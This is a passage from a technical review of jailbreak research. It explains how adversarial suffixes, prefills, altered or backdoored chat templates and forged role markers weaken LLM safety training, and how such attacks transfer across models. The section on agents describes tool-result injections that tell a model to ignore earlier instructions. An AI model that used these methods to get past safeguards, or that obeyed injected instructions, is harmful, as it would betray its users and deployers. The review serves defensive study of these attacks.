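The gains are large on the Llama models and small or absent on the others. Qwen2.5 gained nothing here, which is surprising because prefixes had a 15-point advantage on a Qwen2.5 model in *Beyond Suffixes*. However, spreading tokens through a message differs from putting them all in front, and the two studies also used different judging procedures. The best place for the tokens seems to depend on the model and the details of the attack.

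### What prefixes mean for the attention account

Eddoubi and colleagues also challenge the idea that adversarial strings work by drawing attention away from the request. For successful attacks, they compared the average attention weight that reply tokens gave to adversarial tokens and to request tokens. With suffixes, the adversarial tokens received more attention than the request in later layers, as expected. With prefixes, the models complied even though the request received more attention in most layers, while the prefix received more in some early ones.

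High attention to an adversarial string in the later layers is therefore not a general sign of a jailbreak, and a monitor based on it would probably miss many prefixes. The finding is weaker evidence against the claim that suffixes hijack the closing template tokens, because the two studies used different measures. Ben-Tov and colleagues' dominance score measures contributions to the last of those tokens, while Eddoubi and colleagues measured attention weights from the reply.

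A string of tokens can have a low average weight but a large total. Suppose 20 adversarial tokens each receive a weight of 0.02 and 10 request tokens each receive 0.03. The request has the higher average, but the adversarial string has the larger total, at 0.4 compared with 0.3.

A prefix can also change the states of the request's own tokens, so a closing template token that attended mainly to "limerick" and "cats" would still be affected by the prefix indirectly. Blocking attention from the request to the prefix would test this explanation, but neither group did so. Ben-Tov and colleagues limit their claims to GCG suffixes, so a prefix attack that works differently would not contradict them.

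Jeong and colleagues found partial support for the attention account at other positions. Positions that received more attention from the closing template tokens, measured in the upper half of the layers, tended to reach a lower loss. For most requests, the positions that received the most attention before the search also tended to receive the most afterwards, with correlations between 0.4 and 0.9. This suggests that position matters independently of the tokens the search finds. However, these correlations come from one model and also use raw attention weights.

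### The same text on either side of the assistant marker

A prefill lets an attacker write the opening of the reply, whereas GCG can only make that opening more probable. To measure how much this matters, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Output Prefix Jailbreaks*, compared the same readable text in two positions, at the end of the user's message and at the start of the reply. The text repeated the request and began an answer, much like "Here is a limerick about cats:".

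On 100 harmful requests to Llama 3 8B, the paper reports a success rate of 2% for the suffix and 69% for the prefill. However, the 69% matches the results table's figure for a version of the attack that also changes the user's message. With the message unchanged, the prefill succeeded on 48% of requests. Changing the position alone therefore probably raises the success rate from 2% to something closer to 48%, which is still a very large increase.

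The readable suffix is a weak baseline, so the comparison with GCG is more useful. On AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B, the prefill succeeded 45% of the time and GCG 42%, according to a trained classifier. When every reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, the rates were 99% for the prefill and 50% for GCG. Prefills were also much faster, taking about six and a half minutes to attack 100 requests in a test on Llama 3 8B, while GCG took over 15 hours.

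The prefill worked on only 2 of the 100 requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo when the user's message was left unchanged. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a content filter. Another possible explanation is that the API treated the supplied text as a finished assistant message and opened a new turn after it, so the model did not have to continue it.

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on 32 open models from 13 families. A separate language model wrote readable text that imitated the start of compliant reasoning. The table shows how much this text raised the average attack success rate, in percentage points.

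| Reasoning | Text at the end of the user's message | Text at the start of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Off | +5.0 | +41.4 |
| On | +2.8 | +34.6 |

These figures count a reply as unsafe if either the reasoning or the answer is harmful. On SorryBench, a collection of requests that models should refuse, nine reasoning models with prefills gave unsafe replies 32.5% of the time, but unsafe answers only 16.6% of the time. With suffixes, the figures were 11.8% and 8.5%. Prefills would therefore have a smaller advantage over suffixes in a service that shows users only the answer.

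Prefilling the opening of a reply doesn't always determine the rest, and some commercial models resisted prefills much better than others. On AdvBench, prefills raised the share of unsafe replies from under 2% to over 75% for preview versions of two Gemini 3 models, but only from 1.9% to 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which accepted prefills.

### Which openings work

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 23 kinds of prefill on open models from six providers. They used 179 clearly harmful requests and counted a reply as compliance only if two automatic graders agreed that it gave substantial help. Among six large recent models, five complied with nearly every request under at least one prefill, while the thinking version of Qwen3-Next complied with 75%. Each model had 115 attempts per request both with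 and without a prefill, so the comparison is fair.

Within five attempts, a prefill that made a general promise to help succeeded on 19.6% of requests on average, while one that named the request succeeded on 47.1%. The difference supports Zou and colleagues' decision to repeat the request in GCG's target opening. Other kinds of prefill did even better, and larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones.

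Reasoning sometimes helped models resist prefill attacks. With prefills in its reasoning, gpt-oss-120b complied with only 25% of requests, even when one successful attempt was enough to count. When the attack bypassed the reasoning, the model complied with at least 99%. Several other models gave the harmful help in their reasoning, then often refused in their answer.

### Why the marker makes such a difference

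Wang and colleagues compare the model to a regulator that finds it easier to control others than to control itself, but this analogy doesn't identify a mechanism. Li and colleagues offer a more concrete explanation. Safety training teaches the model to judge harmful text in the user's turn, but rarely harmful text already in the assistant's turn. Fine-tuning also computes the loss only on the assistant's tokens, so the model learns to continue whatever follows the assistant marker. This explanation is plausible and fits the results.

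Their other evidence is weaker. In gpt-oss-20b, prefills raised the entropy of the reply, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, while readable suffixes barely changed it. But refusals use stock phrases, so they are easy to predict. Any attack that replaced many of them with real answers would probably raise the entropy, whatever the mechanism.

Li and colleagues also give what they call a theoretical proof. They assume that the model pays almost all its attention to the last few tokens. After a suffix, those are the closing template tokens, and after a prefill, they are the attacker's text. If V stands for the values that attention collects, then

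output after a suffix ≈ V(closing template tokens)

output after a prefill ≈ V(attacker's text)

They assume that the attacker's text has more harmful values than the template tokens, and conclude that the prefill must be the stronger attack.

This overlooks the information that the closing template tokens have already taken in from the suffix. Their values are independent of the suffix only in the first layer, where each value depends only on the token and perhaps its position. In later layers, the values can depend on the suffix, as the patching experiments on GCG suffixes showed. If the proof were right, optimised suffixes should hardly work either, yet Li and colleagues list GCG among the most effective of 56 jailbreak techniques in their own tests. Their results support the narrower conclusion that readable text before the marker seldom puts the closing tokens into a state that leads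 to compliance.

### Safety training and the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, explain why an opening of a few tokens can have such a large effect. They took harmful requests with harmful answers and compared how an aligned chat model and its base model predicted each token of the answer. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

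D = sum over all tokens t of P_aligned(t) × log(P_aligned(t) / P_base(t))

D is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. Suppose the reply could start only with "Sure" or "Sorry", and the aligned model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.99 while the base model gives it 0.10. D is then 2.22. If two tokens are possible at a later point in the answer, and the aligned model gives one of them 0.52 while the base model gives it 0.50, D is only about 0.001.

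For Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was high at the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Safety training had mainly changed how a reply begins. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

The researchers showed that starting a reply with a refusal is enough to make even a base model look safe. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests, but to only 2.1% when its reply started with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the figure fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models have seen enough text to continue a refusal sensibly, so safety training can achieve a lot just by making the first words of a refusal more probable.

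Ordinary training gives a model little practice at refusing once it has started a harmful answer. People who write example refusals don't normally begin them with half a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that already refuses from the first token rarely produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises what would follow one.

Fine-tuning attacks provide more evidence. Training Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples for six steps raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its predictions changed most at the first tokens. In a separate test with full fine-tuning, the rate reached 88.9%, but only 4.6% when a modified training loss strongly restricted changes to the first five tokens.

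### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 256 safety recovery examples to make safety training reach deeper into the reply. Each example contains a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer and then a refusal. In the gardening case, the reply might start "Sure, here is a limerick" and continue "I can only discuss gardening." People rarely write such replies because they read oddly.

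The training loss also included ordinary requests with the model's usual replies, so that it would stay useful:

loss = 0.2 × average of −log P(refusal | harmful request, first k tokens of a harmful answer) + 0.8 × average of −log P(usual reply | ordinary request)

Half the time k was zero, which gives a normal refusal. Otherwise, it was a random number from 1 to 100. The table shows attack success rates in percent before and after this training. HEx-PHI is a set of 330 harmful requests.

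| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefill of 10 tokens | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| Prefill of 20 tokens | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG on HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG on AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |

The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. But the prefills used to attack the model were openings of harmful answers, like those in the training examples, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the model would handle prefills designed to get around the training. The experiment also covered only one model, and the researchers added the recovery examples after its original safety training.

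### A suffix as an indirect prefill

The probability of getting a harmful answer with a particular opening is a product:

P(opening and harmful answer) = P(opening | prompt) × P(harmful answer | prompt, opening)

Safety training can make this product tiny by lowering only the first factor. Here is how the two kinds of attack might change it, with invented numbers:

| Attack | P(opening) | P(harmful answer after it) | Product |
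|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.0005 |
| Prefill | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Suffix | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

A prefill sets the first factor to 1. A chat user can't write the opening, but can search for a suffix that makes the model write it. GCG's loss is the negative logarithm of this first factor, so a perfect suffix would also set it to 1. This is why Qi and colleagues describe a suffix attack as an indirect version of prefilling.

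The suffix also has a higher second factor in the table. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that prefilled attacks on Gemma 2 2B worked better with a GCG suffix after the request than with a row of exclamation marks. The suffix must therefore affect more than the opening, even though the search optimises only for the opening. This may be one reason recovery training stopped nearly all the prefills in Qi and colleagues' test but left GCG with a success rate of almost 20%. The recovery examples also trained the model directly on prefills, and none contained an adversarial suffix.

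## What changes with another system prompt, template or model

GCG scores a suffix on one exact sequence of tokens, with one system prompt, one template and one set of weights. An attacker who pastes the suffix into someone else's chatbot may be changing all three. The low loss from the search then no longer applies, and only a test can show whether the suffix still works.

### Transfer in 2023

Zou and colleagues tested commercial models on 388 new requests, using three suffixes found in their searches on open models. Two of the suffixes came from Vicuna alone and one from Vicuna and Guanaco together. The table gives success rates in percent.

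| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| An instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| The Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
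| Any of these four strings (the "ensemble") | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The ensemble row, which people usually quote, allows up to four attempts per request. The PaLM 2 figures are also generous, because the researchers sampled eight replies to each prompt and counted the attack as a success if any of them was harmful. Joining the suffixes helped on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4, which more often failed to parse the long string and returned a request for clarification.

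Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models were easier targets because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's outputs. They also optimised a suffix on Llama models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs, and it had the highest average success across a group of black-box models. That average doesn't show whether the suffix did better on Claude in particular, so their explanation remains a guess.

Longer searches could make transfer worse. During the run on all four Vicuna and Guanaco models, success on black-box models rose in the first half, while the loss was dropping quickly, then declined as the loss levelled off. The researchers took this as a sign that the search had begun to overfit to details of the source models that other models don't share. They had chosen the suffix with the lowest loss from each run, so the table may understate what stopping earlier would have achieved.

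*AnchorRep* (2026) found a similar pattern when moving suffixes to other requests. It used 15 suffixes optimised on five open models. Those with a final loss of 1.5 or more worked on 71.3% of other requests, a higher rate than the low-loss suffixes. The most successful suffix had a loss of 2.04 and worked on 93.1%. In a separate test on Mistral 7B, suffixes from only ten search steps worked on 30% of new requests. With only 15 suffixes from five models, the high-loss ones may have done better partly because they came from models that comply easily. These results also measure transfer between requests, which doesn't guarantee transfer between models.

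Some suffixes may carry over because models represent refusal in similar ways. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that suffixes transfer more often when they push the model's state further away from the refusal direction, and also when they shift it more at right angles to that direction. Requests whose own states point strongly towards refusal are harder to break with a borrowed suffix. To test this last finding, the researchers reworded requests to align more or less with refusal, and success changed as predicted on both models they tried. This is better evidence than the correlation alone, although a reworded request may also differ in how harmful it sounds.

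### Transfer to newer models

Newer results on closed models are mixed. Xu and colleagues optimised a TAO-Attack suffix on Vicuna using 25 requests. It succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its success rates were low on GPT-4 Turbo and on the Flash versions of Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2.

Jeong and colleagues report that a version of GCG that spreads its tokens through the message transferred well, at rates equal to or above those of GCG's universal suffixes. They optimised one set of tokens and their positions on Vicuna with 50 requests, then tested it with Zou and colleagues' 388 requests on models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because the tokens were not all at the end of the message, the result is weaker evidence about plain suffixes.

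The most informative test concerns prompt injection, where the attacker's text arrives through a tool. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) ran GCG on Qwen3-4B, which acted as an assistant with access to tools such as email and banking. Each injection was a readable instruction with 15 optimised tokens on either side. An attack succeeded only if the assistant carried out the instruction, for example by sending the email. They then tested injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B on seven other models, with success rates given as percentages.

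| Model | Injection made for one task | Injection made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2 | under 2 |

The injections were about half as effective on other models in the Qwen family and lost nearly all their effect elsewhere. The larger Qwen models may have obeyed some of the instructions even without the optimised tokens, so the figures for the family may overstate the tokens' effect. On Qwen3-4B, the instruction alone succeeded on about 25% of the tasks in a chat workspace and 20% of the banking tasks, though on almost none of the email or travel tasks.

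An attacker may do better without reusing an existing attack. Hofer and colleagues also had GPT-5 write readable injections and improve them by trying them directly on the target. These succeeded in fewer than 5% of runs against GPT-5 itself. But with injections written for many tasks at once, at least one of four attempts worked on 30% of the tasks.

These closed models date from 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer ones since, so none of the figures measures how well a borrowed suffix works against their current models. The fall from 2023 is still large, but part of it may come from the harder task, since the model has to send the right email rather than just start a harmful answer.

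*Snare* (2026) reports that almost no suffix worked both on a model and on a version of it fine-tuned with a small set of extra weights, whichever of the two the search had used. However, the fine-tuning appears to have been the paper's own defence against suffix searches, so ordinary fine-tuning may have much less effect.

### A suffix that changes the subject

A GCG suffix can also fail on the model it was optimised on. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) searched for a universal suffix on each of three models, using 25 harmful requests. They scored the replies with StrongREJECT, from 0 (no harmful help) to 1. The plain requests come from a control in another of their experiments.

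| Model | Plain requests | With the suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.026 | 0.281 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.088 | 0.049 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.095 | 0.026 |

On the Qwen models, the suffix produced compliant replies, but on unrelated topics such as Marvel characters and fitness tips. The scores were lower than for the same kind of request with no suffix. Zou and colleagues tried to prevent such off-topic replies by repeating the request in the target opening, but that apparently wasn't enough here.

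A success rule that only checks for refusal phrases would have counted these replies as jailbreaks. In a transfer test, the same rule could count a suffix as transferring when it only makes the other model ramble.

### The same model with another system prompt

The text around a suffix can change even when the model stays the same. Suppose the garden centre extends its system prompt to "Only discuss gardening. Never write verse." The request and the suffix keep the same tokens but move to later positions. Under the one-way rule, their states can also change because the added words come before them, and so can the states of the closing template tokens. A suffix that barely made "Sure" the most likely first word of the reply may no longer do so.

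*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) tests how a system prompt affects adversarial suffixes, using a harmless rule that the model must never output the word "purple". The researchers optimised suffixes without a system prompt, then added one that stated the rule. With the prompt added, the chat version of Llama 2 followed the rule on 86.3% of the old suffixes, while Vicuna and another instruction-tuned Llama model followed it on almost none.

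When the search was run again with the system prompt in place, Llama 2's protection fell to nearly zero as well. So the system prompt had mostly just stopped the old suffixes from working. An attacker who knows the new prompt, or can guess it closely enough, can search for new ones. The experiment can't show how much a vague instruction to be safe would help, because this system prompt named the exact word the attacker wanted.

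*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) used readable attacks instead of optimised suffixes to compare three conditions on Llama 2 7B. The table shows the attacks' success rates, in percent, according to two graders.

| System prompt | GPT-4 as grader | Llama Guard as grader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 95 |
| Asks the model to be helpful | 82 | 93 |
| Asks for safety and helpfulness | 51 | 74 |

The safety prompt clearly helped, by 41 points with GPT-4 as the grader and by 21 with Llama Guard. It was Llama 2's original system prompt, and Meta withdrew it because the model refused too many harmless questions.

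*RAID* (2025) reports that GCG suffixes aimed at harmful answers succeeded 20% of the time on Llama 2 7B with a basic system prompt. The paper's own method succeeded 60% of the time, down from nearly 100% without a system prompt. A third method, COLD-Attack, fell from 50% with the basic prompt to 20% with a more complex one. These drops are hard to interpret without knowing whether each search ran with the new prompt in place. If it did, the system prompt made new suffixes harder to find; otherwise, the result resembles the first half of the purple experiment.

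*A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (Machado, Macedo and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models with and without a safety prompt, and with and without an instruction to begin the answer in a certain way. The attacks included adversarial suffixes from a genetic algorithm, which improves strings by mixing and altering them and needs no gradients. Small changes of this kind to the prompt could shift attack success by a statistically significant amount. With 520 requests per condition, even a modest shift can be statistically significant, so the result shows that the prompt can affect attack success, but not that the effect is always large.

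### Replacing or removing the template

A system prompt affects a model through its words, but the markers that format a conversation can also affect whether the model refuses. Researchers have kept the request the same and changed the markers around it to see how much safety depends on format. A model that learned to refuse with one arrangement of markers may not refuse with another.

In *ChatBug*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) altered the chat template in three ways. They removed all the markers, so the model received only the words of the request, or they replaced the template with ChatML or with Vicuna's simple format, which uses plain-text labels. The table shows the percentage of replies to AdvBench requests that the classifier Llama Guard 2 labelled harmful.

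| Model | Own template | No template | ChatML | Vicuna's format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3.7 | 40.4 | 37.9 | (own template) |
| Mistral 7B | 22.9 | 55.6 | 9.0 | 4.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 12.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3 | 76.9 | – | 77.7 |

Removing the template made every model less safe. Using the wrong template often didn't reduce safety, and Mistral was safer with another model's template. Jiang and colleagues conclude that safety training carries over from one chat format to another. This fits the results for Mistral and the two Llama models, but Vicuna in ChatML and GPT-3.5 in Vicuna's format did as badly as with no template. Perhaps some models recognise any dialogue layout as a conversation and others need their own, but the experiment doesn't test that.

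The choice of grader also matters here, as it did when researchers removed only the closing tokens. For Vicuna without a template, 90.6% of replies contained no refusal phrase, more than double the share that Llama Guard 2 classified as harmful, so many replies were evidently neither refusals nor harmful.

An adversarial suffix does not necessarily stop working when the template disappears. On Llama 2, GCG alone succeeded on 32.9% of requests and removing the template alone on 12.7%. Together they reached 51.2%. If each had simply had its own independent chance, the combined rate would have been

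1 − (1 − 0.329) × (1 − 0.127) = 41.4%

The combination therefore did somewhat better than two independent attempts would. A suffix has to overcome the model's tendency to refuse, which may be weaker without the usual template markers.

Further training can reduce this dependence on format. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna on requests in altered templates, and after 20 passes through the data the model gave no harmful replies with either ChatML or no template. Its score on a test of conversation quality fell from 6.28 to 6.02 out of 10. The test for harmful replies used the same kinds of alteration as the training, so it can't show how the model would handle a format it had never seen.

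### One space after the assistant marker

Lin, Brown and colleagues found a much smaller change by accident, through an error in another experiment. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024), they added a single space to the end of the template. In the numbered layout, the space would take position 28, and the model would begin writing at position 29. The space is in effect a one-token prefill that doesn't express agreement to the request. The table gives the percentage of 100 harmful requests that each model did not refuse.

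| Model | Usual template | With a space |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3 | 100 |
| Guanaco 7B | 36 | 100 |
| ChatGLM 6B | 8 | 62 |
| Mistral 7B | 21 | 58 |
| Falcon 7B | 73 | 84 |
| MPT 7B | 15 | 21 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 0 |

The researchers count six of the eight models as vulnerable. The effect is clear for the first four, but MPT's rise of six requests could be chance, and Falcon rarely refused to begin with. Larger, 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Guanaco were also vulnerable. To check the refusal-phrase rule, the researchers read 80 replies and agreed with it on 74.

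Their explanation starts with the tokenizer, which stores a word, or its first piece, together with the space before it as one token, because nearly every word in English text has a space before it. A space on its own is therefore rare. In 10,000 samples of web text, a lone space was most often followed by a number. When the researchers added the space to the template, several models began their replies with a number, which is how a numbered list starts, and an apology is not the natural continuation after "1.".

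Llama 2 was protected because it always began its replies with a space, so the attack only added a character the model was about to produce anyway. To test this explanation, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Vicuna on the same 1,000 ordinary examples, but put a space before each reply in one set. The attack worked on 99% of requests to the copy trained without the added spaces and 23% of requests to the copy trained with them. The second copy remained vulnerable to other punctuation marks, which suggests that the training protected it against one character but did not improve its ability to refuse in general.

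They also used GCG to search for the best single token on Vicuna 7B. Among the tokens it selected most often, the best worked on 81% of requests, fewer than the space did. GCG searched for a token that would make "Sure, here is" probable, but a numbered list doesn't start that way. A low loss therefore indicates only one way of complying, and the search doesn't account for others.

### Searching for a better template

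Removing a template often damages the reply. Shen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) note in *TEMPLATEFUZZ* that Llama 3 8B could fall into meaningless repetition without its template, and that its score on a general knowledge test dropped by 30 points. They therefore searched for altered templates that weaken refusals but leave the model's abilities intact. In each round, their program picked a promising template, had another language model rewrite one element, and tested the result on harmful requests and general knowledge questions.

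The tests covered twelve open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The best template for each model succeeded on 90.5% of AdvBench requests on average. Counting a request as a success if any of five templates worked raised the rate to 98.2%. Accuracy on the knowledge questions fell by only 1.1% on average.

These figures overstate the effect of the markers alone, because the program could also change the wording of the messages. The table shows the best template's result on Llama 2 7B when the search could change only one element.

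| Element altered | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0 |
| System message | 28.8 |
| User and assistant messages | 60.4 |
| Role markers | 27.3 |
| Delimiters, such as turn markers and line breaks | 55.2 |
| Text that opens the reply | 55.6 |
| Any of the five | 95.6 |

Role markers and delimiters are the clearest cases of pure format, and changing the delimiters alone jailbroke the model on over half of the requests. New text at the start of the reply may have worked as a prefill rather than as a change of format. The search chose each winning template from 100 rounds using the same requests on which its results are reported, and its automatic judge wrongly counted about 8% of safe replies as jailbreaks. Neither problem could account for a rise from 0% to 55%.

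Shen and colleagues also repeated the cruder *ChatBug* changes on newer models. Without a template, Qwen2.5 7B complied with 5.8% of requests, Qwen3-8B with 12.5% and Gemma 3 4B with 21.5%, compared with 67.1% for Llama 3 8B. Format seems to matter less for these newer models, at least when the markers are missing.

Under the two replacement formats, Qwen3-8B complied with 37.5% and 56.7% of requests, even though one of those formats was ChatML, which Qwen3 already uses. Something other than the basic markers must therefore have changed. The replacement may have left out part of Qwen's own template, such as its handling of reasoning, or the tokenizer may have treated the markers as ordinary text. Such details could also explain some of the other differences between models.

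### Who can change a template

Someone typing into a chat window can do almost none of this, because the service inserts the markers. Most APIs don't let users change the format either. Jiang and colleagues could alter it for GPT-3.5 through Microsoft's Azure service, but not for Claude or Gemini through their APIs.

People who run open-weight models can make all of these changes but have little need to. Others could make such changes without owning the model. Lin and colleagues mention attackers who intercept requests on their way to the model or modify a template in a software library that many developers use.

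The template can also change without an attacker. An engineer can easily add a stray space, and the mistake is hard to spot. Only five of the eight models in Lin and colleagues' study came with a template in their Hugging Face files, so developers using the other three had to find the right format elsewhere. A model could pass its safety tests under one template, and a company could then deploy it with a slightly different one.

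A template can also be altered before a developer downloads it. In GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, the executable template is stored in the same file as the weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a malicious distributor can, without changing the weights, add hidden instructions to the template that take effect only when the user's message contains a certain phrase. Across 18 models, such templates cut factual accuracy from 90% to 15% on average when the phrase was present and had no measurable effect otherwise. Hugging Face's automatic security scans did not flag the files. In April 2026, the site hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files, many from third parties who had repackaged someone else's model. A developer who downloads one can compare its template with the one the model's original developer published.

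## Role markers forged inside a message

An attacker who can't change the template can still write text that looks like part of it. A user of the gardening bot could type the characters of the end marker and the start marker, then "system", a line break and "Limericks about cats are allowed." If the model receives the same tokens the template uses for a real system turn, only position distinguishes this rule from the garden centre's own. The owner of the web page about roses could hide a forged turn there in the same way.

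### One string, two encodings

Serving software often fills in the template first and then tokenizes the result. If the tokenizer recognizes special tokens wherever their characters occur, a marker typed by a user becomes a real one. In *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compared this to SQL injection, an attack on websites in which text typed into a form runs as a database command.

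The server's tokenizer can also treat a marker typed by an attacker as ordinary text. Hugging Face's library has a setting for this, split_special_tokens, but it is off by default. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Qwen3's start marker, whose twelve characters can become either one special token or six ordinary ones. Both versions decode to the same text, so a log of the conversation doesn't show which one the model received.

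Zhan and colleagues found that in vLLM, a common program for serving open models, markers typed into user messages or tool results reached the model as special tokens. Their experiments don't cover hosted services that reject such text.

Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, give a condition for safety. Let C be the set of special tokens that the template uses, and E(t) the set of tokens that the tokenizer produces from a message t. Nobody can forge a special token through text if

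E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every possible t

A message must never produce one of the template's special tokens. A tokenizer with the default setting breaks this rule even in the simplest case, a message consisting only of a marker's characters.

### How much forged markers help in agents

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) tested forged markers on agents, programs in which a language model uses tools such as email or banking software. The attacker controlled only the text that a tool returned. In the plain version, the attacker wrote an instruction to ignore all earlier instructions, followed by a new instruction. In the ChatInject version, the attacker put the instruction to ignore earlier ones between system markers and the new instruction between user markers, using the target model's own template.

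The researchers tested the attack on two benchmarks. InjecAgent measures whether a model calls the attacker's tool after reading a poisoned tool result, and in AgentDojo the agent carries out complete tasks. Averaged over six open models, forged markers raised the attack success rate from 15.13% to 45.90% on InjecAgent and from 5.18% to 32.05% on AgentDojo. Adding an invented conversation in which the assistant agrees to the attacker's plan raised the InjecAgent average to 52.33%.

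The effect of forged markers varied widely by model. On InjecAgent, they raised the attack success rate from 0% to 57.3% for GLM-4.5 but only from 16.5% to 17.7% for Grok-2. Chang and colleagues suggest that the effect on Grok-2 was small because its template marks the roles less distinctly. Markers from another model's template were usually less effective than the target's own, though Qwen3's raised the success rate on GPT-4o from 9.6% to 31.7%.

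In one test, the researchers rewrote Qwen3's markers in look-alike Unicode characters. Attack success on AgentDojo fell from 54.8% to 17.5%, the same rate as with no markers. The change affected both the characters and the tokens, so the test can't show which of them mattered.

### Keeping the text and changing the tokens

Zhan and colleagues kept the characters the same and changed only the tokens. Like Chang and colleagues, they tested attacks in tool outputs, not user messages. Their forged block closes the tool's turn, opens a system turn containing the attacker's instruction, and reopens a user turn. An attack succeeds if the model then calls the attacker's tool.

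They prepared four versions of each injection. The first three have exactly the same text.

| Version | How the markers reach the model |
|---|---|
| Special | As special tokens |
| Special, equal length | As special tokens, with ordinary words elsewhere split into extra tokens |
| Ordinary | As several ordinary tokens each |
| Plain labels | Replaced by words such as "System:" |

The equal-length version is a control. Splitting the markers adds between 7 and 33 tokens to the prompt, which might weaken the attack by itself. The researchers therefore added the same number of tokens to a prompt that kept its special markers and computed

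gap = success rate (special, equal length) − success rate (ordinary)

They used 400 cases for each of InjecAgent's two attack types, which make the agent either take a harmful action or steal data. The table gives success rates in percent and the gap in percentage points.

| Model | Attack | Special | Special, equal length | Ordinary | Plain labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Harm | 84.8 | 83.4 | 75.3 | 20.4 | 8.1 |
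| | Theft | 90.9 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 41.6 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harm | 98.2 | 97.8 | 39.7 | 51.6 | 58.2 |
| | Theft | 99.5 | 99.2 | 49.1 | 53.4 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Harm | 71.5 | 71.1 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 60.0 |
| | Theft | 92.3 | 92.7 | 27.2 | 8.0 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Harm | 85.0 | 84.8 | 26.2 | 31.1 | 58.6 |
| | Theft | 76.9 | 78.6 | 39.3 | 57.8 | 39.3 |

On three of the four model families, changing the tokens lowered the success rate by 39 to 66 points. The extra tokens made almost no difference. On Llama 3.1, markers encoded as ordinary tokens were even less effective than plain labels. Moving the extra tokens from the start of the tool result to right next to a marker still left every large gap above 39 points.

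### Why Qwen3-8B differs

Qwen3-8B often followed the forged turn even without special tokens, apparently because it recognised the markers by their spelling. When Zhan and colleagues capitalised the first letter of each marker, which kept the number of tokens the same, the attack's success rate fell by another 39 points on this model and changed by less than 10 points on the others.

Reasoning seems to help Qwen3-8B recognise role markers written in ordinary tokens. With reasoning switched off, the success rate for ordinary tokens fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while the rate for special tokens rose slightly, widening the gap from 8 to 50 percentage points. A special token seems to take effect immediately, whereas without one the model has to infer from the text that a new turn has begun.

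The small gap also depends on the wording of the forgery. Another forged block, which included an invented assistant reply, succeeded in about 94% of cases with either kind of token. With a third block, the gap was 18.8 percentage points.

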